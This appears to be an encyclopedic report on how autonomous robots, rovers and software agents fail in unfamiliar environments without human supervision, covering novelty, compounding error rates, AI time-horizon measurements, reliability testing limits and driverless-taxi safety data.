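# Autonomous machines in unfamiliar environments without human supervision: failure rates, mission time and cost

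## Novelty, supervision and failure: the basic terms

Engineers send robots, vehicles and software agents to work in poorly surveyed places where nobody can quickly step in, such as the surface of Mars, the sea under polar ice, or a building the machine has never entered. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have argued for years that such machines cope badly with conditions their designers did not foresee. The strong form of this argument is that the resulting failures, delays and costs are large enough to rule out leaving a machine alone for long. How far this is true depends a good deal on what counts as unforeseen and as a failure.

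On 6 August 2021 the team behind NASA's Perseverance rover was waiting for its first core of Martian rock, having sent the commands for the whole job. According to NASA, the drill reached its full commanded depth of 7 centimetres and left cuttings around the hole. But the sample tube was empty. *Perseverance samples its first (two) rocks*, in Astronomy, reports that a probe measuring the sample's volume had met no resistance. The rover photographed its surroundings and the inside of the hole, but the team still could not find the core. After about a week, Scientific American reported, the team concluded that the rock, a flat stone nicknamed Roubion, had looked sturdy but was loose and grainy inside, and that the drill had turned it to powder.

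Louise Jandura, the chief engineer for sampling, wrote that the rover's hardware had performed as commanded, and that the rover would move on to rocks that should be more like the ones her team had tested on Earth. Soon afterwards it cored a different rock. NASA engineers then collected crumbly stones on Earth to work out how to drill them.

### Agents, unknown environments and novelty

The Perseverance rover is an *autonomous agent*, a machine or program that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without a person choosing each action. Autonomy comes in degrees, even within one machine. The rover has driven about 90% of its distance by itself (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, *Planetary Exploration 3.0*), but people on Earth still check the arm's movements for collisions before it makes them. A machine can also be autonomous without being able to adapt. Pioneer 4, an American lunar probe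 of 1959, had no radio receiver, so nobody could have supervised it. It ran on a hydraulic timer and a light sensor, and could not respond to anything its builders had not wired in.

An *unknown environment* is a setting whose relevant properties the designers could not list or measure beforehand. Mars is the most visited planet after Earth, but it can still be unknown in this sense. The team's pictures of the rock Roubion, for example, did not show how well its grains held together. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) leaves most factory and warehouse robots out of its survey because their owners know and largely control the surroundings, so running them for long periods is only a matter of keeping the machines in working order. A 2018 NASA workshop on autonomy concluded that the data and models that learning systems would need did not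 yet exist for the destinations it considered.

The standard account of what goes wrong in such places comes from a field called open-world AI. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as the study of sudden, unannounced changes that violate a designer's explicit or implicit assumptions, or that fall outside an agent's training data. The agent must detect the change, work out what kind it is, and adjust, with little time or experience and without developers to retrain it. At Roubion, the implicit assumption was that a rock that looks solid will survive drilling. The rover's probe detected the problem, but people had to diagnose it, which took a week, and then make the adjustment.

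*Novelty* is a condition that breaks an assumption made by an agent or its designers, so it is always relative to an agent and a task. If the engineers had designed and tested the drill for crumbly stone, Roubion would not have been novel. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example from CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent chose each push by predicting its effect, using fixed values for gravity and the length of the pole. When the researchers changed the simulation's values within reasonable limits but not the agent's, the agent kept the pole up just as well. Conversely, a trivial change can make a strategy fail. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, mention a folder that becomes read-only, which stops a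 program that planned to write its results there but does not affect one that planned to write elsewhere.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, treat novelty as a property of the environment instead of defining it relative to the agent, on the ground that two agents with different histories could otherwise never face the "same" novelty. Their definition is useful for ranking agents on a benchmark. The relative definition seems better for estimating failure rates, because a failure depends on the machine's assumptions as much as on what it encounters. Under the relative definition, the rate of novelty on Mars depends on the machine and the job it is doing.

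Holder and colleagues define novelty as change that degrades performance. This makes "agents do badly under novelty" true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for testing agents, avoids this problem by classifying changes by their effect on the best solution. Some changes make the solution longer, such as a door that now needs two keys. Others open a shortcut or leave the best solution unchanged. In this report, novelty covers all of these.

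*Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the task solvable. Whether Perseverance was brittle at Roubion depends on how its task is defined. It may have been impossible to get an intact core from that rock with that drill, but it was possible to get a first core from another rock in the area, although the rover needed people to send it there. An agent can avoid brittleness by adapting to the change or, like the CartPole agent, by not relying on the detail that changed. Holder and colleagues report examples of both from SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that tested agents on hidden changes.

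### Why nobody can step in

*Oversight* is a person's ability to notice a problem and correct the machine in time to matter. Distance makes this hard on Mars, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. The rest of the exchange between the machine and the ground team usually takes longer. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) also lists the wait for a usable link, the slow transfer of the large maps and images that planners need, and the planning itself. Ono and colleagues list the mental capacity of the ground team as a bottleneck alongside delay and bandwidth.

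Sea water absorbs radio waves, so a submerged vehicle has to rely on slow acoustic links or surface to report, and under ice it cannot surface. Kunze and colleagues see a close parallel between underwater and space missions because communication is limited and nobody can fully map the working area in advance.

Machines within easy radio range can also lack oversight if there are more of them than people can watch. In *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), software assigns activities to the exploration robots, while a human supervisor follows the whole group on one screen and can interrupt. Spacecraft operators have a similar problem, since a growing number of small probes must share the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network.

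Having no oversight is different from having delayed oversight. Amini and colleagues mention a proposed Mercury lander that would work through six weeks of night without any contact. A Mars rover has delayed oversight, and how much the delay matters depends on the problem. Amini and colleagues compare the time the command loop takes with the time in which events unfold. Deep Impact, a spacecraft that NASA aimed at a comet 7 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres per second, had to steer itself at the end because no message from Earth could have corrected its course in time. The powder at Roubion was not getting any worse, so waiting a week for an answer lost time but did no other harm. A rover sliding down a slope has the same radio link as the rover at Roubion, but it effectively has no oversight because a command would arrive too late to help.

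Delayed oversight therefore tends to slow a mission, whereas a machine with no oversight might be lost. The lost time can be substantial. Nearly half of the Martian days in Perseverance's first three science campaigns did not advance the campaign, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). Spacecraft designers make the same trade-off with *safe mode*, in which the craft stops work, protects itself and waits for instructions. This works where waiting is harmless and operators will eventually make contact, but a vehicle under ice with a draining battery cannot rely on either condition.

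### Faults, errors and lost missions

A machine in an unfamiliar environment can stop for reasons unrelated to novelty. One such reason is a *fault*, a part or program that no longer works as designed. On 30 October 2026 the regular signal from Perseverance's UHF radio to its main computer stopped, and the rover went into safe mode. The backup radio was putting out only about half its expected power, David (2026) writes in *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*, so engineers shut both radios down and switched to a much slower direct link to Earth. Science observations stopped. Three weeks later, Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars*, the team hoped to resume them by the end of November. The designers had foreseen the loss of a radio and provided a spare and a rule for what to do, though nobody seems to have expected the spare to be weak. Counting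 such a stoppage as a failure to handle novelty would overstate the case against autonomous machines.

The effect of a fault or a novelty on a mission depends on who can repair the damage. In *recovery*, the machine repairs it alone. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes service robots whose software monitored its own components and restarted them on demand. Such repairs usually take little time. Counting every error, including those the robot repaired, gives a much higher failure rate than counting only unfinished tasks. The STRANDS robots could not recover from rarer problems, such as a failed computer part or a subtle network fault.

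An *intervention* is any unplanned human action needed for the machine to continue. The usual measure, *mean time between interventions*, is operating time divided by the number of interventions. It gives some indication of how often a machine needs people but very little of how much of their time it takes, because it weights all interventions equally. In 2005, people on Earth spent 39 Martian days analysing, planning and sending commands to free the Mars rover Opportunity from a sand ripple, and the measure gives that effort the same weight as somebody pressing a reset button.

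A *mission-ending failure* is one from which neither the machine nor its operators can recover. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, met the same kind of hazard in 2009 when it got stuck in soft soil. It had similar help, but months of effort failed to free it, and it never drove again. Whether this counts as mission-ending depends on the mission, because a rover that cannot move can still take measurements where it stands. At worst, a mission-ending failure means losing the machine and all the work it had yet to do, while an intervention takes time and costs the wages of the people who work on it.

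A short interruption can also cause a longer delay. Dawn, a NASA spacecraft with an electric engine that had to thrust for long stretches, missed four days of thrust on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres and reached its first planned orbit 26 days late. Amini and colleagues cite a projection that missing seven days would have delayed it by about 50 days, so each missed day added roughly a week.

### The argument in three steps

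The case against long unattended deployment runs as follows:

1. A long mission in an unknown environment will meet novelty.
2. Current agents handle novelty badly.
3. Nobody is there to help in time.

From this its proponents infer more failures, longer missions and higher costs.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, calls incomplete or incorrect expertise an inevitable challenge for every fielded system. His hypothetical example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal work that strays into a region of unfamiliar kelp, distorted sonar and volcanic vents whose chemistry degrades its batteries. Ono and colleagues give real examples. The asteroid Bennu turned out to be so rocky that the OSIRIS-REx team replaced its planned laser navigation with an experimental camera-based method, and the heat probe on the InSight lander never reached its target depth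 in the Martian soil. These cases show that surprises happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, because they were chosen for being surprising. The first step requires a rate of novel conditions per day, per kilometre or per task.

To show that agents handle novelty badly, researchers must run the same agent on the same task before and after a change it has not been told about, and check that the task is still solvable. The drop in success rate is the *adaptation gap*. Researchers cannot measure it from field records alone, because those records mix failures caused by novelty with failures from other causes, such as worn-out radios. They also need a standard for judging how well the agent performs, and human performance is the natural one. Holder and colleagues cite tests with altered physics in a simulated game, where humans still did better than the agents.

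The absence of human help matters only when a person could have solved a problem that the machine could not. Opportunity needed people to get it out of a sand ripple. Help apparently could not have freed Spirit from soft soil, and a robot that can restart by itself does not need help. Judging the effect of supervision therefore requires records of what people did when they intervened, and some judgement of what would have happened if they had not.

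Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion that unattended work is impractical depends on quantities, and it cannot be true in every case. Kunze and colleagues report that wave gliders, simple low-powered vehicles that cross the open sea, have covered 7,400 kilometres in 221 days.

The people who make the argument draw different conclusions from it. Open-world AI researchers such as Langley and Holder and colleagues want agents that can revise their own knowledge. Space researchers mostly start from the lack of timely help and conclude that missions need more autonomy. Grande, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061*, hold that where plans are uncertain and contact is rare, operators must give machines goals instead of fixed sequences. They list weak validation methods and a lack of trust among the obstacles. Both groups want research into the remedy, so they have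 some interest in the problem looking serious. Amini and colleagues also blame institutional culture for the scarcity of autonomous missions, and complain that functions already proven in flight go unused. If they are right, the scarcity is weaker evidence about the machines' abilities than it appears.

The rival view is that general-purpose AI models have weakened the second step. This has some logic, because if novelty is relative to what an agent assumes, fewer things should be novel to a model trained on a large share of what people have written, including descriptions of crumbly rock. Holder and colleagues also expect language models to help. The most favourable result comes from Singh and colleagues, who gave seven models computer tasks to carry out by typing commands, then changed the software environment without telling them. On one of three sets of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from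 88.8% to 79.7%, a drop of 9.1 points compared with an average of 16.5 for all seven models. On the other two sets, it lost more than 21 points. The selection of tasks may also make GPT-5.5 look better than it is, because the researchers kept only changes that it had overcome at least once. However, they had also aimed those changes at GPT-5.5's own assumptions, which would have the opposite effect.

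So the second step looks weaker for software than it did, at least for the best models on some tasks. Extending this to robots requires the further assumption that they can also recover from failed actions. An agent whose terminal command fails usually loses only seconds and can try something else, but a rover that drives into soft sand may not get a second attempt.

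## How error rates, mission length and cost are connected

A machine that seldom makes mistakes can still be likely to fail on a long mission, because every step is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that a mission has *n* steps, that each step fails with probability *q* whatever happened before it, and that a single failure ends the mission. The machine gets through the first step with probability 1 − *q*, through the first two with probability (1 − *q*)², and through the whole mission with probability

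(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a rover has to carry out 200 steps, such as short drives, arm movements and measurements. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of finishing. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 82%. A short trial might not reveal much difference between these two rovers, since over 20 steps the first would finish 82% of the time and the second 98%.

When *q* is small, the chance of success is close to exp(−*nq*), where *nq* is the expected number of errors. That number is 2 for the less reliable rover and 0.2 for the more reliable one. A machine needs half the error rate to have the same chance of success on a mission twice as long.

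For continuous work, engineers replace the error rate per step with the *mean time between failures* (MTBF). The chance of lasting for a time *t* is then

exp(−t / MTBF)

If each of the rover's steps takes ten minutes, 200 steps take about 33 hours. An error rate of 1% means an MTBF of about 17 hours, so the chance of finishing is exp(−2), or 13.5%, almost the same as before. This formula requires a constant *hazard*, meaning that a machine still working after 30 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. With a constant hazard, a machine with an MTBF of 17 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 17 hours without a failure.

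### Repairing errors

Most machines can recover from some of their errors, but the calculations so far have treated every error as final. If a machine repairs a share *r* of its errors by itself, its effective error rate falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *r*). A rover that makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those errors has an effective rate of 0.1%, so it completes its mission about 82% of the time.

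In an unknown environment, recovering from errors may well be easier than preventing them. The builders would have to foresee most of what could go wrong to prevent nine errors in ten, while the machine can repair errors without that foresight, provided it notices that something has gone wrong and has something else to try.

*r* is easy to overestimate, though, because it is a share of all errors, including those the machine never notices. A robot that repairs 95% of the errors it detects, but detects only half of them, has an *r* of 47.5%. With a 1% error rate, it would finish the 200 steps about 35% of the time. Some repair attempts also make matters worse, as when a rover spins its wheels in soft sand and digs itself in. For robot arms, *r* doesn't have to be guessed, because experiments have measured recovery rates directly.

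### The price of waiting

With delayed oversight, an unrepaired error costs a wait instead of the mission. If each step takes a time *s* and each wait a time *W*, the expected length of the mission is

ns + nq(1 − r)W

The rover has 33 hours of work to do. If it repairs none of its errors and waits a day after each one, the two expected stops add 48 hours. The mission then takes 81 hours on average, more than half of it spent waiting.

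| Errors per step | Share repaired by the rover | Chance of finishing without help | Expected stops with help | Expected length with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 13% | 2 | 81 hours |
| 1% | half | 37% | 1 | 57 hours |
| 1% | nine in ten | 82% | 0.2 | 38 hours |
| 0.1% | none | 82% | 0.2 | 38 hours |

With a 1% error rate, the rover will probably fail if nobody can help it, but with a control room one day away it finishes in about two and a half times the planned time. This assumes that the ground team can fix every error. If one error in twenty could not be fixed, the chance of finishing would be about 90%.

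These lengths are averages, and actual lengths vary widely. With two expected stops, about one mission in seven would have four or more, and so lose at least four days. A stop can also delay a mission by more than its own length, as Dawn's missed days of thrust did, and a formula that only adds up waits would not predict the extra delay.

Money follows from time and risk:

expected cost = (cost per hour × expected hours) + (cost per stop × expected stops) + (chance of loss × value of the machine)

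The value here includes the work that the machine had yet to do.

The same quantities determine when a machine should stop and ask. Suppose that something has gone wrong, and let *a* be the chance of losing the machine if it acts alone and *w* the chance of losing it if it waits for help. Waiting is cheaper on average when

(a − w) × value of the machine > cost of one stop

In an invented example, operations cost $2,000 an hour and each stop takes $20,000 of staff time to resolve, so a stop with a day's wait costs $68,000. A $50 million rover should then wait if acting alone raises the chance of losing it by more than about 1 in 700. A $100,000 inspection robot with the same costs per stop should carry on unless acting alone raises the chance of destroying it by more than 68 percentage points.

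If the rover ran a 1% risk of loss each time it dealt with an error alone, expected losses from the two errors expected over the 200-step mission would be about $1 million, compared with $136,000 for two stops. For the cheap robot, the same risk would mean expected losses of only $2,000.

With these figures, a rover should wait for instructions even if it could handle a problem safely 99.8% of the time. A rover that often stops for instructions may therefore still assess its surroundings well, and long delays on an expensive mission are weak evidence about what it could have done alone.

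The rule is of little help in two situations. The first is when waiting is more dangerous than acting, as it can be under ice, and the machine has to act however poor its judgement is. The second is when the machine cannot estimate *a* even roughly. If it has not detected that an assumption has failed, it will tend to underestimate the risk and carry on.

### Half-lives and time horizons

The largest body of data on whether errors compound in this way comes from software agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on each task, runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best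 model in the original study, it was 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did. On this model, each agent has a half-life, which is equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

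If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon for any success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. A 27-hour horizon at 50% then implies horizons of about 4 hours at 90% and 24 minutes at 99%. The rover needed a 99.9% success rate on each step for an 82% chance of finishing, and the horizon at that rate would be a little over two minutes.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly with task length. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, or the pool may have mixed stronger and weaker people, with the stronger ones accounting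 for most of the successes on long tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a skilled person with little prior knowledge of the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would also treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a robot that patrols a building for a month is not doing a month-long task, although it does have to get through the month without a failure it cannot repair. Converting a time horizon into a mean time between failures for such a robot would require separate data on how often things go wrong while it runs.

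The figure is also specific to its tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The ratios are rough at best because they compare an extrapolated benchmark with company records. But they suggest that an agent's record on well-specified tasks is a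 poor predictor of its performance on messier work, and work in an unknown environment is likely to be messier still.

The number of hours is uncertain even on METR's own tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated from METR's earlier data that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27 hours could then be as low as 12 or as high as 62. The rate of growth was much more robust.

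### Does the hazard stay constant?

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*). The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

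There is another rival in which errors need not accumulate at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, rather like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon *H* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability *H*/(*H* + *t*). METR's own curve is a more flexible relative of this one. For a 27-hour horizon, the three curves give very different answers away from the middle:

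| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.1 hours | 24 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling hazard (Weibull, *k* = 0.6) | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| Difficulty rating | 3 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

An operator who wants to leave a machine alone needs the 99% column, but the data are weakest there. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. The 24-minute figure is therefore probably too high. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

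Shortening tasks may not make agents much more reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty for the models barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. If that is right, cutting a 30-minute task to five minutes would barely improve an agent's chance of success, and the smooth extrapolations that give 99% horizons of 24 minutes or 1.5 minutes are hard to justify.

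It is also doubtful that the hazard falls within a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, each with a constant hazard, most runs on the hard tasks would fail early. After five hours, nearly all the surviving runs would be on easy tasks. The failure rate among survivors would be about three-quarters lower than at the start, although no agent had become more reliable.

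*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves of the usual shapes cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely the curves are measured. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53, close to the value Ord had found persuasive. METR's repeated runs show that real tasks also vary in difficulty for a given model. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

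Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short and a long task, which must be true for the formula (1 − *q*)ⁿ to hold. The test used chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each as 24-step tasks, and eight times each as the first half of 48-step tasks. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short tasks, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long ones. The average error rate over those steps was therefore about 0.6% per step in the short tasks and 1.4% in the long ones.

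Qwen3-8B did much worse on the second 24 steps. Under a constant hazard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right, but the actual figure was about 50 percentage points lower. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, and a rover does not receive its whole mission as one list. But a language model that controls a robot has to process a growing record of its actions, so measuring its per-step success rate on short jobs and raising it to the power of *n* could be too optimistic.

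### Errors with a common cause

The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail in an unfamiliar environment. A single unforeseen condition can cause errors at many steps, either because the steps all rely on the same false assumption about the environment or because each error leads to the next. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) notes that errors can compound when an agent bases later decisions on an earlier false estimate of its situation.

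Suppose that nine missions in ten have no errors, while the tenth meets a condition that causes errors in 20 of its 200 steps. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of missions finish without an error, instead of the 13% given by the compounding formula. The formula can therefore badly understate the chance of success when errors cluster, and an engineer cannot tell from the average error rate alone whether they do.

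However, clustering makes the remaining failures harder to deal with. If errors are independent, sending two of the 82% rovers gives a 97% chance that at least one finishes. But if both rovers share the false assumption, the second will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Retrying has the same weakness. For instance, a second attempt at the crumbly rock Roubion would probably have produced more powder.

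A day's wait for the ground team can also be more useful when errors have a common cause. A team that diagnoses the cause at the first stop may prevent the other 19 errors, whereas each stop fixes only one error if they are unrelated. A machine that can only repair the symptoms may keep making the same mistake. Recovery rates measured on dropped objects and missed grasps are therefore weak evidence of what a robot will do when one of its basic assumptions is wrong.

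The hazard can also vary with time and place. New equipment often fails early because of manufacturing defects, and old equipment because parts wear out, so a good record in the middle of a machine's life is a poor guide to its reliability at either end. Changes in the hazard during a mission matter fairly little if planners know about them, because the chance of finishing depends on the total hazard along the way. Suppose that the rover has 180 easy steps with an error rate of 0.1% and 20 hard ones with a rate of about 9%. The average is still 1%, and the chance of finishing alone is about 12%, almost the same as before. But if people supervise only the 20 hard steps and can correct any errors there, the rover has an 84% chance of getting through the rest by itself. This works only if somebody can identify the hard steps in advance, and in an unknown environment some of them will look easy.

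## How much testing can prove about conditions not yet met

The calculations so far assumed that the error rate was known. Engineers have to estimate it from tests, and the machines they would most like to run without supervision fail so rarely that tests produce few failures to count. A robot that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1% or 2%.

The compounding formula also works backwards. If trials are independent, a high failure rate *q* makes a clean record over *n* trials unlikely, and the highest *q* that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

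(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *q*, the left side is close to exp(−*nq*), and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the robot with 100 clean trials, the bound is 3%.

### A thousand successes in a thousand trials

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, including folding towels, unscrewing a nut and putting halved oranges on a juicer. The arms first imitated people who had steered them by remote control, then improved by trial and error on the real equipment. They succeeded in all 1,000 final trials.

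The rule of three puts the failure rate for the whole set at no more than 0.3% per trial. At that rate, the chance of completing 200 such tasks in a row is about 55%, which is a pessimistic limit, not a forecast. Someone who considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the tests should now put the chance of 200 more successes at 83%. To be 95% confident that the chance of completing 200 tasks in a row is at least 95%, an operator would need about 11,700 trials without a failure.

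The bounds for single tasks are weaker, because each task had only a share of the trials:

| Task | Trials, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of 200 in a row at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 300 | 1% | 14% |
| Placing oranges on the juicer | 150 | 2% | 2% |
| Pushing a block, bowling, pouring, unscrewing, folding boxes | 100 each | 3% | 0.25% |
| Removing squeezed oranges | 50 | 6% | under 0.001% |

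The pooled 0.3% therefore applies only to a mix of work in which three in ten jobs involve towels. The totals also combine two versions of the control software. Each version usually had 50 trials per task, which gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. Lei and colleagues did not test the faster version on removing squeezed oranges because it was prone to sudden jumps in position on that task and they judged the test unsafe. The perfect record therefore excludes a combination of software and task that the researchers had reason to think might fail.

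### Failure rates too low to test

Where lives depend on a machine, the required failure rates are far lower, and the testing time becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli of NASA, 1993) gives the example of a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

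Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But each successive bug shows up more rarely, and finding the 23rd would require running the program for about 340,000 years. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written backup programs, since nobody can show that such programs fail independently.

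The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. A tester who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for a time *t* without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. By the same reasoning, a system that has run for a year without failing has about a 9% chance of running for ten more years without failing.

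*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test the injury rate.

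All these results depend on how low the failure rate has to be. If an inspection robot is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, ten robots can demonstrate that rate in under two weeks, provided none of them fails. The argument applies much more strongly to a machine that could kill someone or is too expensive to replace.

### Evidence other than test hours

Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worried that people who follow a standard without estimating reliability where they could may miss chances to reduce risk.

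A test record can support stronger claims when it is combined with earlier evidence, such as the history of similar machines or the quality of the design work. But an optimistic engineer can assume almost anything, so conservative Bayesian methods use only a few beliefs that the engineer can defend and take the worst case for everything else. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any tests, that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and they want to show that its failure rate is below 0.3%. The worst case consistent with their belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.3%. They would then need about 260 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, compared with 1,000 without the prior belief.

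If the engineers had been only 50% sure, they would have needed about 1,015 trials, so their prior belief would not have reduced the number of trials. The method therefore depends on strong earlier evidence, which is hard to get for an unknown environment because the history of similar machines comes from places that somebody has already visited.

Simulation makes trials quick to run. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. A rover that plans once a day may not qualify, however, because they expected slower systems to need more computing for each decision, and somebody also has to check whether each answer was right. The simulator must also include the conditions that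 matter. If the engineers had filled a simulated Mars with rocks as firm as the ones they had drilled on Earth, a million simulated cores would not have revealed the problem at Roubion.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do, but it relies on stated assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings. At Roubion, the drill did what the team had commanded, so even a sound proof that the software would carry out its commands correctly would not have prevented the empty tube.

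Proof is more useful for a small backup program, such as one that only stops the machine. Suppose the main program fails once in 1,000 missions and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any error. If the main program's failures are independent of whether the backup contains an error, the chance that both fail on a given mission is at most one in 100,000. This calculation avoids the assumption that Butler and Finelli rejected, because it uses the chance that the backup is flawed instead of its failure rate. But the backup must be simple enough to be free of errors, and it needs a safe action to take, which a vehicle under ice may not have.

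### Driverless taxis: the miles that were driven

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The project later became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The taxis had 0.67 crashes that injured anyone per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, which works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

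The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone.

The rule of three also applies to results for single cities. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, so the rate is probably below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate. It also had none in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound is 0.35 per million. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta results alone do not yet show that the cars are safer.

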